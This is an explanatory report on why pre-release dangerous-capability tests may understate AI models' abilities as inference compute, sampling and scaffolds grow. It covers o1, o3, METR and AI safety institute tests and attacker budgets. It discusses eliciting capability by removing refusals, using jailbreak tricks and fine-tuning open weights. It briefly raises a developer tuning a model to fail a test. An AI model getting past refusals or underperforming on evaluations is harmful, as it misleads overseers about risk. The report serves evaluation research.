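# Inference-time scaling and the risk that pre-release capability tests understate what an AI model can do

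## Capability tests before release, and what changed with OpenAI's o1

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, run dangerous-capability tests on it. These tests check whether the model could cause severe harm, or help a person cause it, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed, and compare the test results with it. If the model scores well below the threshold, the company releases it with ordinary safeguards.

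Inference-time scaling means getting better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. If a model scores higher with more computation, its test results depend on how much computation the testers allowed, and someone who uses more after release may get better results. Evaluators knew this in principle by 2023, but it became pressing in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to use extra computation well.

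OpenAI described its tests of o1 in a system card, the safety document a developer publishes alongside a model. According to *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, OpenAI rated the model medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before release, but OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) leaves out their results.

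### How a low score becomes a reason to release

Success and failure on these tests carry very different weight. When a model completes a task, the matter is settled: it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability, and adds that an ability seen in one setting may not carry over to another. A failure settles much less, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it a bad prompt, a broken tool or too little time. Yet a developer who wants to release a model needs the opposite kind of bound, a ceiling on what anyone could get it to do. The reasoning that turns failures into a ceiling, often called an inability argument, runs like this:

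1. To cause the harm, a person would need the model to do certain tasks.
2. The tasks in the test are no harder than those.
3. The testers tried to get the model to do the test tasks, and its success rate stayed below the threshold.
4. Nobody who uses the model after release will try harder, or more cleverly, than the testers did.
5. So nobody will get the harmful tasks out of the model.

Developers tend to argue for the early steps and leave the premise about effort unstated. A participant in a forum discussion of the o1 system card stated it in December 2024 and thought it almost certainly false, because a few testers work for a few weeks, while after release a great many users try things the testers never thought of. The commenter proposed giving testers some advantage that users will lack, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or permission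 to train it a little further.

Elicitation is the effort, during a test, to get a model to show its full ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes a developer using a "bounding adversary", a tester at least as dangerous as the people the developer worries about. The premise is that if this tester fails, those people will too. This is hardest to defend for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because later training or software could make the model much more dangerous than it was when tested.

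### Tokens, budgets, scaffolds and samples

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces them one at a time, and each one takes computation. Training is the large one-off computation that produces the model. Inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model runs. Researchers also call it test-time compute, though "test" here does not refer to safety testing. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. The model can use much of that budget on a chain of thought, the working it writes out before its final answer.

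A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, built several scaffolds for an early set of experiments. The simplest had a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for running Python code. The most elaborate added web browsing, file editing and vision. At each step, it also generated eight candidate actions and kept the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. A better scaffold can therefore be a way of using more inference compute, so the two are hard to separate cleanly.

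The model picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can produce a different answer on every run. Each run is called a sample. A user can use more compute in two ways. Serial scaling puts the extra compute into one longer attempt. Parallel scaling puts it into many separate attempts, then chooses among them by a majority vote, a scoring model, or an outside check such as running the code. A capability curve plots the success rate against the compute allowed, instead of giving a single score. The curve reaches a plateau when more compute adds almost nothing.

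### What evaluators already knew

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, had pointed out that a developer can reach a given level of performance by using more compute either in training or each time the model runs. Later that year Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, extended the point to anything that makes a finished model more capable without training a new one. They called these post-training enhancements and sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training).

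These enhancements improve different skills on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues compared them using a common unit, training compute. They measured the performance of a model trained with compute C after adding the enhancement, then estimated the training compute C′ that a plain model of the same family would need to perform as well. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance as much as training with five times the compute would have.

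Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Two of the enhancements are effectively inference scaling. On a mathematics benchmark, generating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the one that a trained verifier rated highest gave a gain above 26, at about 200 times the running cost. In AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, a model with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat a model with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples, even though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

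Davidson and colleagues' individual figures are uncertain. They ran no experiments and worked from other people's published results, some of which compare models that had not used their training compute efficiently. A large gain can also mean only that extra training does little on that benchmark, and they judged some of their own estimates implausibly high. But their policy conclusion depends only on the rough size of the gains. They wanted testers to use the best enhancements available, still treat the result as a lower bound, and add a safety buffer, so that safeguards start at a level of ability below the dangerous one. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel then tried to predict how much later enhancements would add. They described their write-up as incomplete and full of guesswork.

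METR addressed the same concern in its elicitation guidelines of March 2024. It tells evaluators to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, because someone may steal or modify the model, large numbers of people may try many approaches, and a developer might have tuned the model to fail the particular test. The guidelines list more inference compute among the features of a good agent. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It conceded in its *Autonomy Evals Guide* that the method could still underestimate a model's capabilities.

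In early 2024, compute did not look like the main problem. METR ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 tasks with 500,000 tokens for each, a budget meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Performance had plateaued by that point. METR found that OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate of a simple GPT-4 agent from 5% to 30%. METR's later work on prompts, tools and action selection raised it only to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. A tester could reasonably conclude that a competently tuned model with a generous budget would show most of its capability, although METR expected "substantial headroom" to remain.

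### o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs, to teach the model to produce a long chain of thought, notice mistakes in it and switch approach when one was failing. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows in two charts that accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rises with training compute and, once training is finished, with test-time compute.

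Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by a constant factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such a chart can look like steady progress while the compute needed for each step grows exponentially. Roughly, accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute), where b is the number of percentage points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. If b were 10, a user with 100 times the tester's compute would get a score 20 points higher, and the tester could find half of that gain by using ten times as much compute. The straight line can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and a tester can't work out from the formula where it will bend.

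OpenAI also reported that parallel scaling raised o1's scores. GPT-4o, its leading model before o1, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams. o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem, 83% by majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI gave a version of o1 further training in coding. Under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem, this model scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile of human contestants. It would have scored about 156 if OpenAI had picked the 50 at random from the model's candidates. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

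The gains were uneven, which matters for safety testing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, o1 scored 77.3% with one sample and 78.0% with a vote among 64, according to OpenAI's table. In biology, the vote scored slightly lower than the single sample, 68.4% against 69.2%. Voting helps when the model produces the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but it can do little when the model lacks the necessary fact. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports only modest scores for o1, well below its results in mathematics and programming.

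Three months later that changed. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested OpenAI's next model, o3, at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for the 100 tasks that it keeps off the public web:

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
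| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Dividing tokens by samples gives about 56,000 in both columns, so the whole 12-point gain came from running more attempts of the same length. That is about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the benchmark, and ARC Prize thought no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. OpenAI had trained the tested version on part of the public puzzle set, and the o3 it released the following April was a different version.

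o1 added to the older concern by offering a general way to improve performance with more compute. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were mostly separate techniques, each suited to some kinds of task, and METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving well within a budget that testers could afford. OpenAI built the ability to use extra compute into the model, over a range wide enough that a tester might never reach the point where performance levels off. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on earlier research to estimate that ten times the inference compute often improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute (pre-training is the first and largest stage of training). On that estimate, a user who uses a hundred times as much inference compute as the tester did is in effect using a model from a later generation.

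### Three claims inside one worry

People who said that o1 would make capability tests unreliable often didn't distinguish between several claims. A model's success rate, S(b, f, n), depends on its token budget b, its scaffold f and the number of attempts n. Testers measure S at their own settings, but the argument for release holds only if S stays below the threshold at the settings used by everyone who will have the model.

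One claim is that the same model, in the same software, succeeds more often when it is allowed to compute for longer. OpenAI's chart of o1's performance against test-time compute is direct evidence for this in school mathematics. In 2024, it was an open question whether the claim also held for planning a cyberattack.

Tests can also understate what a model can do because someone may build a better scaffold, the software around the model, after release. This can sharply raise the success rate without any change to the model or the budget. The evidence for this was mixed. METR had gained little from its work on GPT-4 agents, but when it tested o1, it declined to treat its result as a good upper bound on the model's capability, partly because early adjustments to the scaffold had helped so much.

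The claim about n is that a user can try more often than the tester did and keep the best result. In the programming contest, ten thousand submissions reached a gold-medal score because the contest's grader marked every one of them. An attacker has the same advantage if they can easily check each attempt, but not if they can learn whether a recipe works only by trying it in a laboratory.

Testers can pay for a larger inference budget or more attempts, but building a better scaffold takes skilled labour and time, and they have little of either before a launch.

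### Who raised the alarm, and who was less worried

Within days of o1's announcement, a forum post, *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, connected it with misuse. The post mainly warned that anyone with enough computing power might add o1-style reasoning to a model with public weights and run it for as long as they could pay. It quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, saying that the company aimed for future versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". It also suggested that new algorithms might become irrelevant because more compute would be enough. That goes too far, because o1 was itself an algorithmic advance. Performance also rises only logarithmically with compute, so brute force quickly becomes expensive.

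OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem. In its *o1 System Card*, it warned that the new reasoning ability "could form the basis for dangerous applications". In a passage on its method, which Zvi quotes, it told readers to treat the results as a lower bound, because further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more than the tests found. OpenAI responded by releasing the model in stages and watching how people used it.

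Zvi thought this inadequate because a release decision needs an upper bound on capability. He also objected that OpenAI had not tested what it sold. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint (an earlier saved state of the model) and judged that the results still applied because the later changes were small improvements in following formats and instructions. The tests also left out o1 pro, a version that uses more compute on each answer and was on sale at launch. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the evaluations were meant more to certify that models are not dangerous than to show off what they can do. But a checkpoint that follows instructions badly is the wrong thing to test for that purpose, because its failures may have little to do with what the released model can do.

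Ryan Kidd, an AI safety researcher, drew a more reassuring conclusion early in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, had described a "deployment overhang," in which a developer that has trained a human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Kidd argued that this looks much less plausible if the best performance costs about $3,000 per task, the estimate for o3 at its highest setting. By the same reasoning, the running costs that make such a model expensive to test would also prevent a terrorist group that stole it from getting much out of it.

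How much protection that gives depends on who the attacker is and how long the price stays high. Kidd estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, so a $3,000 task would cost $3 after three years. He also allowed that a state with enough chips could still use a stolen model to the full. The supply of computing for this kind of use has kept growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put one-year growth in agentic inference capacity, the computing available to run AI agents, at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for compute capacity.

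## Deciding whose resources the test must match

Before running a test, a tester has to pick a token budget, a deadline and a level of skill. Each choice is a guess about who will misuse the model later. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a test result depends on the AI model, the test procedure and the threat model (an account of who might do what harm, and how).

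The same paper calculates how much a failed attempt should reassure testers. Suppose a skilled team would draw out a dangerous ability nine times in ten if the model had it, and would seem to find it one time in ten if the model did not. One failure by that team raises the odds that the model lacks the ability ninefold. A fixed list of questions that draws out the ability once in a thousand prompts needs roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. To estimate the nine-in-ten figure, testers need a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model they already know has the ability. Without one, they can't say how strong an attacker their failure represents.

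### Money, time and skill

The usual candidates are a lone novice, a funded group, a state and the developer's own staff. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The table below uses Zhang's bands for money and time, except in the last row. Its pairings of money and time are only typical, since a poor attacker may have plenty of time and a rich one very little.

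| Whose effort | Money | Time | Skill and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Under $1,000 | Up to a month | Types prompts into the ordinary app |
| Funded group | $50,000 to $1 million | One to six months | Builds its own software around the model |
| State | Over $10 million | Six months or more | Retrains the model, perhaps from stolen weights |
| Developer's staff | Whatever compute the company assigns | As long as the company uses the model | Full access, including unreleased versions |

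Zhang based the money bands on the costs of real attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, so at least one private group belongs in the band for states. None of these attackers was buying computation, so the figures are a better guide to what such people can raise than to what they would spend on an AI model.

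Attackers may also have far more time than testers, who often get a few weeks with a model. Zhang cites figures for 2025 from the security firm Mandiant showing that about two in five network intrusions went undetected for more than a month. Participants also spend the first part of a test learning the environment, so a short test may end before they are working at full speed.

The way a developer releases a model determines what access each of these people gets. A novice using a closed model (one that people can reach only through the company's service) faces the model's refusals and the company's monitoring. According to Google DeepMind's policy, as Zhang quotes it, the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with biological and similar weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, someone more skilled can remove the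 refusals, and the novice can download that modified copy.

When the feared ability is speeding up AI research itself, the test should match the resources of the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, sets one threshold for this ability at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. These researchers can use the same computers as the testers, and for longer. A test that stops at an amount of computing convenient for the evaluation team can understate what the research teams get from the model a week later.

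### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a shared feature of company policies, meaning that companies intend to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. The policies differ in how they relate this testing to an attacker's resources.

OpenAI's framework aims to approximate the high end of what the company expects threat actors to get out of the model. It calls for testing with the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Testers should also account for the access outsiders will have, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. In theory, this closes the gap Zvi complained about in 2024, when OpenAI left o1 pro out of its tests. But an attacker can use more compute than the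 highest setting on sale provides, by feeding the results of one run into the next or starting a thousand runs.

Microsoft's policy, as Zhang quotes it, comes closer to a rule about budgets because it tells testers to extrapolate from the resources they use in elicitation to those available to the actors. A company that tests with $2,000 of compute per task and worries about a group with $200,000 should therefore estimate what the model could do with the larger sum.

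In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. Microsoft's extrapolation rule scored 75% on the criterion about matching the effort of threat actors. It lost marks because Microsoft doesn't say what resources it assumes those actors have. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether its testers extrapolated far enough or needed to extrapolate at all. Stelling and colleagues judged only published documents, so a company may do more in practice than its policy promises.

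OpenAI has much the same gap. Its framework ties the lower of its two biological thresholds to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the higher one partly to experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, describes the middle of three cyber tiers by the help a model gives to "small organizations". OpenAI doesn't attach a sum of money or a length of time to any of these labels. A small organisation might have $5,000 or $5 million, and the right token budget for the second is a thousand times that for the first.

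Zhang found the same vagueness in a survey of twelve company policies as they stood in April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either cyberattacks or weapons. Magic, a small developer of coding models, gave the most specific description. Its malicious actor has the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute, which is enough detail for a tester to set a budget.

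These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra, a new model, came close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework and placed Astra over that threshold.

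### Tiered elicitation and budget-calibrated scoping

Zhang proposes describing the attacker first and deriving the test from that description. Each of the six attributes has four or five tiers, 29 in all, and a tester picks a tier, or a range of tiers, for each. One of Zhang's two worked profiles is a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, good technical skill with AI, little knowledge of its target and a deadline within a week. The other is a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone for several months with less than $1,000 and no special skill with AI. They need different tests, even though someone might call both "moderately capable". For the gang, Zhang suggests several linked sessions that check whether the model speeds up research on a target. For the researcher, who already has the knowledge, Zhang suggests testing the model's help with planning, with experts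 rather than undergraduates as participants.

Under tiered elicitation, testers decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's ability based on the attacker's technical tier. To imitate a basic attacker, who only types prompts, they might try known tricks for getting past refusals. To imitate an expert, they could use fine-tuning, systematic optimisation of prompts and custom scaffolds. Zhang wants testers to register in advance which methods go with which tier, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial, so that nobody can choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results.

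Budget-calibrated scoping applies the same idea to money. If the attackers of concern have moderate or high budgets, a test that costs very little will probably underestimate what they can do. Zhang also asks whether success within 5 attempts or within 100 better reflects what a given attacker can afford, a choice that evaluators seldom make explicit when they report a score.

No one has tried the proposal on a real release, and it leaves out the hardest step, which is converting a budget into a token limit for each task. A tier such as "$50,000 to $1 million" does not determine that limit, because the attacker must divide the money among compute, staff, equipment and failed attempts, and token prices change. The top of the tier is also twenty times the bottom, a wide enough range to change the test result by itself. Even so, another expert can dispute a written assumption of $300,000 more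 easily than a description such as "well-resourced".

### Both ends of the curve

Most tests allow a single, fairly modest compute budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring performance over a wide range of compute. In their view, results at the high end show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at the low end show how accessible the ability is, including to people with little money.

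If a model fails a dangerous task even at the largest budget anyone could plausibly afford, poorer attackers using the same methods should fail too, so testing at smaller budgets adds little. This assumes that more compute doesn't make the model worse, which McFadyen and colleagues note can happen on some tasks. Smaller budgets become important once the model succeeds. Two models might each complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks with 10 million tokens, while with 100,000 tokens the first still completes 50% and the second only 5%. They would score the same in a test at the larger budget alone. But anyone with a subscription could use the first model's ability, so its safeguards have to work on every user. For the second, the developer could restrict the largest budgets to customers it has checked and watch for accounts that use unusual amounts of compute. That protection disappears if someone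 steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

### Who can pay for the difference

The main objection to testing at very large budgets is that hardly any attacker could afford them. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, as in the logarithmic formula for the curve, then gaining Δ points multiplies the cost by 10^(Δ/b). In o3's ARC-AGI runs b was about 5, so gaining 10 points multiplies the cost by 100 and gaining 20 multiplies it by 10,000. Someone in Zhang's lowest budget band could pay for 38 tasks at o3's $26-per-task setting but for none at its $4,560 setting.

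This is a good argument about novices, but it doesn't apply to the developer's own staff or to a state, and it is weaker than it looks for organised crime. The ransomware group Conti spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. A group like that compares the cost of an attack with the ransom it expects, so $4,560 a try may be cheap.

The other reply is that the price of a fixed capability keeps falling. If the price falls by a factor g each year, a fixed sum buys gᵗ times as much computation after t years, and the score it can reach rises by b × t × log₁₀(g). With b at 5 and a tenfold yearly fall, that is five points a year with no improvement to the model or its software. Each equal gain in score requires exponentially more computation, but the price also falls exponentially, so each gain takes the same time to become affordable. The cost objection therefore holds only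 for a time, and how long depends on how fast prices fall.

Prices per token are at least consistent with Kidd's estimate of a tenfold fall each year. ARC Prize's figures for o3 in December 2024 work out at about $80 per million tokens. Zhang gives the April 2026 list price of Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as $3 per million output tokens. That is about a 27-fold fall in sixteen months, or roughly twelvefold a year. The comparison is crude because the two prices come from different companies, one for a pre-release model and the other a published list price, and K2.5 may be better or worse than o3 at any particular task. The short lag between closed and public models is a firmer reason to expect cheap access, because the original developer no longer controls the price once comparable weights are public. According to Zhang, Epoch AI put this lag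 at six months to a year in 2025.

Prices per task are harder to interpret, because they depend on both the token price and the number of tokens used, and testers now allow many more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the usual published limit is 64,000 tokens per question, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million. An attempt that used the whole allowance would take 78 times as many tokens, enough to cancel almost two years of prices falling tenfold a year. So the cost of getting the best available result on a task can rise while tokens get cheaper. Whether a fixed result gets cheaper also depends on how many tokens newer models need to reach it, which a price list doesn't show. Estimates differ even for a single past run, with Kidd's figure for o3 at its highest setting about a third lower than ARC Prize's.

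In dollar terms, though, the largest budgets that testers now use look small beside what attackers have. McFadyen and colleagues' cyber data allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short hacking exercises and 100 million on a long simulated attack. At K2.5's output price, those cost at most $150 and $300, which a lone novice could afford. The models tested were OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which may cost more, and an attacker who succeeds one time in ten has to pay for about ten runs. Even at ten times the price, a single attempt at the long attack would cost at most $3,000. For cyberattacks at these budgets, it is hard to argue that no attacker could afford what the tester spent.

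### An attack that comes within reach

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer releases a model at $10 per million tokens. The model can carry out a particular attack on a company's network, but doing so takes 50 billion tokens, including failed attempts, and costs $500,000. A small criminal group has $50,000. The price of this model, or of an equally able one, then falls tenfold each year.

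| Time after release | Price per million tokens | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $10.00 | $500,000 |
| 6 months | $3.16 | $158,000 |
| 12 months | $1.00 | $50,000 |
| 24 months | $0.10 | $5,000 |

If prices fall tenfold a year, the group can afford the attack twelve months after release. The wait in years is log(C/B) / log(g), where C is the cost at release, B is the attacker's budget and g is the factor by which prices fall each year. If prices fell only threefold a year, the group would wait about 25 months. A lone attacker with $1,000 would wait about 32 months at the tenfold rate. A scaffold that halved the tokens needed would shorten both waits at the tenfold rate by three and a half months.

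If the tester had matched the group's budget on release day, the test would have stopped at 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what the attack needs, and might well have recorded a failure. To cover the group for T years, the tester must spend B × gᵀ at release-day prices, which for one year is $500,000 on this single attack. A tester who can't pay that must estimate the result from smaller runs, or test again before the price falls far enough for the group to afford the attack. The developer of a closed model can delay that point by keeping its price high, but only until a rival sells the same ability for less.

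## Fitting prompts, tools and agent software to the model

A large budget does little good if the software around the model doesn't suit it. Testers often start from the scaffold that worked for an earlier model, and its prompts, tools and output formats reflect that model's strengths and weaknesses. A new model that fails in different ways can then score low for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

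### Why a scaffold may not carry over

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper, read a random sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
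| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

A scaffold built for GPT-4 should detect when the model is stuck in a loop and interrupt it. That would have helped o1 in only two of its 32 failures, while a scaffold that kept it from quitting early might have helped in half of them. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, which solved more of the easier tasks and so failed on harder ones. In some of those failures, stopping early may have been sensible.

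The same mismatch had shown up in o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. METR found that it did no better than the best public model on tasks testing autonomy and AI research, but could not confidently set an upper bound on its abilities. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), o1-preview planned well and wrote good code in one go, but handled tools and feedback poorly in a basic scaffold. It matched the best public model once METR used it as an adviser to other agents.

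Small faults matter because an agent takes many steps and can make a mistake at each one. At each step, the software sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, the model writes a command, and the software runs it and adds the result to the record. The software can't run a command written in slightly the wrong format. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of steps contain a mistake the software can't recover from. A model that would otherwise always succeed then completes a 5-step task 90% of the time, but a 50-step task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the software instead returns an error message and lets the model try again, the same fault wastes about one step in fifty. Badly fitted software therefore lowers success rates most on long tasks, which are also the most like a real attack.

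### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

Testers find these faults by reading transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. The score alone doesn't reveal the faults. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a pass rate does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra bit of effort would help.

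METR's guidelines of 2024 sort failures into three kinds. A spurious failure comes from something that modest further work would remove, such as a broken tool. A real failure reflects a limit of the model. A trade-off is a failure whose cure tends to cause others, as might happen if urging a model to persist made it waste its budget on dead ends. The guidelines treat each kind differently:

1. The testers run the agent on practice tasks and look for the most important causes of failure.
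2. They fix or patch the spurious ones. For real ones they make an honest effort to improve the agent, by training the model further or changing the scaffold.
3. They run the agent on the scored tasks. They may still correct spurious failures here, by repairing the problem and running the task again or simply by counting the run as a success, but they leave real failures alone.
4. For trade-offs they have a choice. They can correct them in the scored runs as if they were spurious, or work on at least the five most important types in practice and let whatever remains count against the model.

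The estimate then depends on sorting the failures correctly. METR concedes that this takes a lot of labour and that mistakes skew the result in either direction. Testers will underestimate the model if they count a fixable failure as real, and overestimate it if they count a real failure as spurious.

The practice tasks have to be different from the scored ones because some changes help only by luck. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good scaffolds on the scored tasks, and chance moves each result by about 5 points in either direction. The best of the ten will score roughly 8 points above its true level. The inflated score makes the model seem more dangerous than it is, but the tester may also have discarded a scaffold that works better on real tasks, in which case the test understates what an attacker could do.

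In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, calls tuning on the scored data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends setting aside two to five items to explore by hand, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Small task sets are common in cybersecurity, and with 40 tasks this split would leave only 8 to 12 to score. If a model solved half of those, its score would have a standard error of 14 to 18 percentage points, against 8 if all 40 counted. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and it largely leaves agents, and so scaffold design, to other documents.

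### METR's test of o1

METR's pre-release test of o1, published in January 2025, is the clearest case of a scaffold hiding a model's ability. OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint, not the released o1 or o1 pro. METR ran it on 77 tasks and expressed its overall performance as an amount of human working time. With METR's first scaffold, the checkpoint scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about one hour. After METR tailored the scaffold to o1, the score rose to about two hours.

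Developers often argue that a new model adds little risk because equally capable models are already on sale. METR's test results for o1 would have supported that argument with its first agent but undermined it with its second.

METR had little reason to think two hours was the limit. When OpenAI's system card came out in December 2024, Zvi reasoned that if 70% of the observed failures were spurious, removing even some of them would greatly improve performance, and that anything as simple as a misunderstood tool format would be very easy to fix. One of METR's testers replied that "spurious" was a broad category, and that with earlier models a small amount of work had fixed about half the issues METR put in it. At that rate, a little more work would have fixed about a third of o1's failures. The tester added that a few days of work had also improved o1-preview a good deal, and that outsiders'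 scaffolds had made it substantially better at coding after release.

METR's later figures make o1's lead over Claude look smaller. They use the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an agent completes half the time. METR's June 2025 table gives o1 with its tailored scaffold a horizon of 39 minutes (uncertainty range 18 to 82) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 minutes (13 to 58), so the ranges overlap widely. These figures don't contradict the two-hour figure, which is based on a different measure. Claude ran in the same public scaffold that METR had used for GPT-4, so some of o1's lead in either test could come from the extra work METR put into o1's scaffold.

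### The joint US and UK test

The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested a pre-release version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, so their published scores already reflect some tailoring to the model.

Their simple agent ran commands and received the results in an isolated Linux machine. It had a command line, a Python interpreter, file-editing tools and, for hacking tasks, a program that turns compiled software back into a readable form. In the US hacking tests, the agent made ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 messages per attempt and one tool call per message. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. These details differed in the other tests.

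Staff ran preliminary versions on practice tasks, read the results, fixed the faults they found and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they reduced them using the practice tasks and ran the full set again. This mostly keeps tuning separate from scoring, but by the second round staff had seen the full results, which could have influenced what they fixed.

| Test | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
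| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 46% | 46% |
| Software engineering, single attempt (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, single attempt (UK) | 57% | 58% |
| Improving machine-learning models, average attempt (US) | 48% | 49% |

The institutes' report gives the success rate on apprentice-level tasks as 46% in its summary but 36% in its detailed results. The 36% is probably a mistake. There were 13 such tasks, each either solved or not, so six successes would give 46%, but no whole number of successes gives 36%. The 36% also appears as o1's score on one sub-category, finding vulnerabilities.

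o1 scored higher than the other models only on the US hacking challenges, where it solved everything that any of them solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them did. The standard errors are about 8 points, so the gap in overall scores could still be due to chance. The institutes also warn that these errors don't reflect how much the results would change with a different agent.

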